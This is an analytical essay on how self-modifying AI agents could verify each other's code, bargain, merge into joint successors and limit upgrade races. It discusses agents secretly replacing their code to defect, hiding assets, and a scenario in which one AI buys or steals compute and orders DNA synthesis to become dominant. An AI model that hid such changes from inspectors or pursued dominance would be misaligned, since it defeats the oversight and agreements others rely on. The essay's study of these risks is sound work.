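Critch and colleagues suggest that software agents that can repair themselves could rewrite their own decision procedures to be cooperative, then show each other the new code. A proof based on that code is useful only while the machine keeps running it.

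Suppose one agent inspects another's program, and the two agree to cooperate later. Each day, there is a 5 per cent chance that the inspected agent secretly replaces its hardware or code with something that will defect. After n days, the probability that the inspected program is still running is 0.95ⁿ. The agreement is better than mutual defection only while that probability is above 1/2, which it is for 13 days. If the wait is longer, the other agent should insist on another inspection.

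An inspection has to cover more than the lines of code that choose between cooperating and defecting. If another part of the agent can rewrite those lines, the proof must show that it won't do so before the agreement is complete. This resembles an agent's problem of trusting its own successor, except that one agent does the rewriting and another has to trust the result. A fixed end date makes the proof easier, because it only has to cover what the agent might become before then.

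A hardware upgrade can break an agreement even if the code stays the same. Suppose two CUPODs search for proofs until they run out of time. On slow machines they find nothing and cooperate. On fast enough machines, each proves that the other will defect, and so defects. Two FairBots do the opposite, defecting on slow machines and cooperating on fast enough ones. An inspector therefore needs to know both the agent's program and how much computing it can do before it acts.

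Program-game theorems don't cover changes of this kind. Critch and colleagues give each program a true copy of its opponent's code, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave imperfect code-reading to future work. But Critch and colleagues show that an agreement can allow for some randomness. One version of FairBot cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, so if q is 95 per cent, they both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time. The randomness could represent a fault rate that both agents know about, but the result doesn't protect against an agent that hides a change.

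Agents may instead be able to punish a breach once they discover it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify only afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, secretly switching from cooperation to defection raises an agent's payoff from 2 to 3. If the other agent discovers the switch with probability c and can impose a penalty F, switching lowers the agent's expected payoff when cF is above 1. With an even chance of discovery, the penalty must be more than 2 to deter switching. However, a self-improving agent that cheats successfully might use what it gained to become too strong for anyone to punish.

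### Changes before the deal

An agent can also modify itself before bargaining starts. Suppose one of the agents dividing 10 units makes itself unable to accept less than 6 and lets the other agent inspect the change. The other agent can then take 4 or get nothing, so it takes 4. The first agent gains by becoming less flexible, much as the customer in Botworld gained by installing the program that the trader wanted to see.

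The other agent has to verify that the change is real and that the first agent can't undo it. If the first agent could secretly restore its old code, it would do so once it met resistance, so the other agent could ignore the demand. Verification also takes time. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Both may do this before either can verify what the other has done.

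To see how much the delay matters, suppose each agent locks in its demand at a random moment within the same hour, unless it has already verified the other's commitment. If verification takes v minutes, the chance that both lock in is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{v}{60}\right)^2.$$

The chance of a clash is 19 per cent with a delay of 6 minutes and 75 per cent with a delay of 30 minutes, so faster inspection makes a clash less likely. But real agents wouldn't choose random moments to commit. Each would do better by committing first, so both would hurry, and their commitments would tend to come close together.

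The other agent could also prepare, by adopting a policy of accepting 4 units only 80 per cent of the time when it meets an agent that has locked in a demand for 6. The demanding agent then expects 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 units, less than the 5 it would get from an equal split. When faced with such a demand, the agent using this policy averages 3.2 units, though it could have 4 by always accepting. The policy works only if the agent adopts it, and proves that it has, before the demanding agent makes its demand.

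An agent can also reduce the damage from threats by making a change in advance. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes one such change, a *surrogate goal*, in which an agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about something new than about the agent's original goal. For example, if the agent values its factories, the successor might care slightly more about an otherwise worthless statue. Anyone trying to extort the successor would then threaten the statue. The successor should make the same concessions it would have made to save the factories, but if bargaining fails, the factories survive.

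The other agents would have to verify that the successor's new goal is real and that the successor doesn't bargain harder because the factories are safe. The Center's researchers think surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making other commitments. They also warn that if developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, they could accidentally prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no one is available to ask.

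### Building a joint successor

Agents that don't trust each other to keep an agreement could hand everything over to a new agent. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai imagines two AIs that build a third, which tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions. They transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Dai argues that this may take fewer resources than trading, because trading partners have to keep watching each other. If the two AIs merge, they only need to verify the new AI's goal while they are building it. He thinks this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

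That seems right for the successor's code, since both founders can watch every part go in. But each founder must also verify that the other has handed over everything, including any spare machines or copies of itself. They could transfer their assets in small steps, so that neither gains much by stopping early. If each contributes 5 units in 100 steps and they take turns, one founder is never more than 0.05 units ahead of the other. This doesn't stop a founder from keeping assets it never declared.

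The founders still have to bargain over the weights, and small differences can greatly change the outcome. Suppose the successor controls 10 units, and each founder values every unit equally. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the successor spends all 10 units on the first founder's goal. If instead n units are worth √n to each founder, so that each additional unit is worth less than the last, the successor divides the units in proportion to the squares of the weights. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then give the first founder 6.9 units and the second 3.1.

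In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) also found that two rational AIs may refuse to merge into an AI that is rational by the standards of ordinary decision theory, but agree to merge into one that isn't. For example, if the successor can achieve only one of the founders' goals, both founders might accept a successor that tosses a fair coin to choose between them, but neither would accept one that picks the other's goal. Yet an agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities never strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing the better option. To guarantee the coin toss, the founders would have to give the successor a rule in addition to its utility function.

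Researchers disagree about whether AI systems could merge in practice. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs will probably coordinate much more easily than people, for example by combining their utility functions. *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* objects that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine, and compares reading an AI's code to looking at a scan of someone's brain. This objection is strong for systems like today's neural networks, whose goals nobody knows how to read. It would be weaker for agents that had redesigned themselves to be easy to inspect, which an agent that wanted partners would have a reason to do.

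Even a well-built successor may later modify itself, so the founders need some assurance that it will keep the agreed mixture of goals when it does. A single agent needs the same assurance to trust its successor, but here two agents with different goals must both be satisfied.

### An upgrade race

Two agents might also want an agreement about hardware. Suppose they compete for 10 units, and each can spend 2 units on a faster processor. If both have the same hardware, they get 5 each. If only one upgrades, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Subtracting the cost of upgrading gives the following payoffs.

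| | Other doesn't upgrade | Other upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't upgrade | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Upgrades | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets one more point by upgrading, whatever the other does, so both upgrade and get 3. Their faster processors cancel each other out. If the agents could agree not to upgrade and verify that neither had, each would get 5, so inspections would be worthwhile if they used up no more than 2 points per agent.

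Imperfect inspections can be enough. Suppose one agent upgrades secretly, and the other finds out with probability c, early enough to upgrade as well. The cheating agent gets 3 if it is caught and 6 if it isn't, so cheating is worth 6 − 3c on average. Keeping to the limit is worth 5, which is better if c is above 1/3. If the upgrade takes effect too quickly for the other agent to respond, finding out doesn't help and the limit fails.

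A new chip factory is hard to hide, but an agent that rents distant computers might go unnoticed. Software improvements leave even less visible evidence, and a limit on processors could push both agents to compete through software instead.

A limit is not always worth having, because hardware can do useful work as well as win contests. Suppose each upgraded agent also produces y units on its own. If both upgrade, each gets 3 + y. The limit gives each 5, so the limit helps only when y is below 2. The agents could instead agree to divide the 10 units equally, whatever hardware each has. An upgrade would then be worth y − 2 to the agent that made it, so each would upgrade exactly when the new processor produced more than it cost. This agreement removes the race without giving up useful improvements, but it must still hold after one agent has become much more powerful than the other.

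### Trade against self-improvement

People who write about self-improving AI often expect one agent to end up in control of everything, because each improvement would help it make the next and extend its lead over its rivals. This follows only if self-improvement is the fastest way to become more capable. If an agent could improve faster by trading, its progress would depend on the rest of the economy, and its trading partners would progress too. If developers also sold or shared their best algorithms, a rival could quickly build an equally capable agent. A single winner is more likely if the leading developer keeps its algorithms secret.

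Suppose an agent's capability is √(HS), where H is its amount of hardware and S is the quality of its software. It can buy hardware with money it earns by working for others, but it has to write the software itself. It starts with one unit of each and has 100 units of effort, each of which can add one to either H or S. If it puts all its effort into software, its capability rises to √(1 × 101), or about 10. If it puts half into earning money for hardware, its capability rises to √(51 × 51) = 51. Even if hardware costs four times as much, the agent should still put about half its effort into earning money, so it has a strong reason to trade.

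The usual reply is that an agent may improve itself faster than it can find partners, agree on terms and verify that the partners will keep to them. Suppose it improves its software by 2 per cent a day. After a month it is about 81 per cent better. If negotiating a deal took all its attention for that month, the deal would have to bring a larger gain to be worthwhile. The agent might also have outgrown what its partner was offering by the time they signed. But this reply assumes that the agent can't negotiate and improve itself at the same time.

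Yudkowsky describes a scenario meant to show how quickly a single AI could pull ahead. The AI first rewrites its software, or buys or steals access to many more computers. Later it sends DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within three days, and uses the resulting proteins to build better machines. Much of this is trade, and the trades are quick because they involve standard goods from suppliers that don't need to understand or trust the AI. So trade alone doesn't prevent one agent from becoming dominant, but it is more likely to if rivals can buy the same things and the most valuable inputs come from partners that can bargain for a share of the gains.

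Trading AIs could also become a single agent without one of them first outgrowing the others. In *trade or merge?*, Dai suggests that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge to get the most out of cooperation.

Whether a change counts as trade or self-improvement depends on what counts as one agent. Two agents might each be able to modify the other but not itself. The first improves the second so that it will do a certain job better. The second, now more capable, improves the first for reasons of its own. If each change makes the recipient 10 per cent better at making further changes, then after ten changes each, both are about 2.6 times as capable as they were. Similarly, two functions in a program that call each other are recursive as a pair, even though neither calls itself.

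If each machine is a separate agent, the two are trading services and not improving themselves, but the same physical events are self-improvement if the pair is one agent. Each machine must rely on changes that the other designed, so making an agreement and trusting a successor are parts of the same problem. Before accepting a change, a machine needs to know that the other will keep to their agreement and that the modified machine will still pursue its goals.
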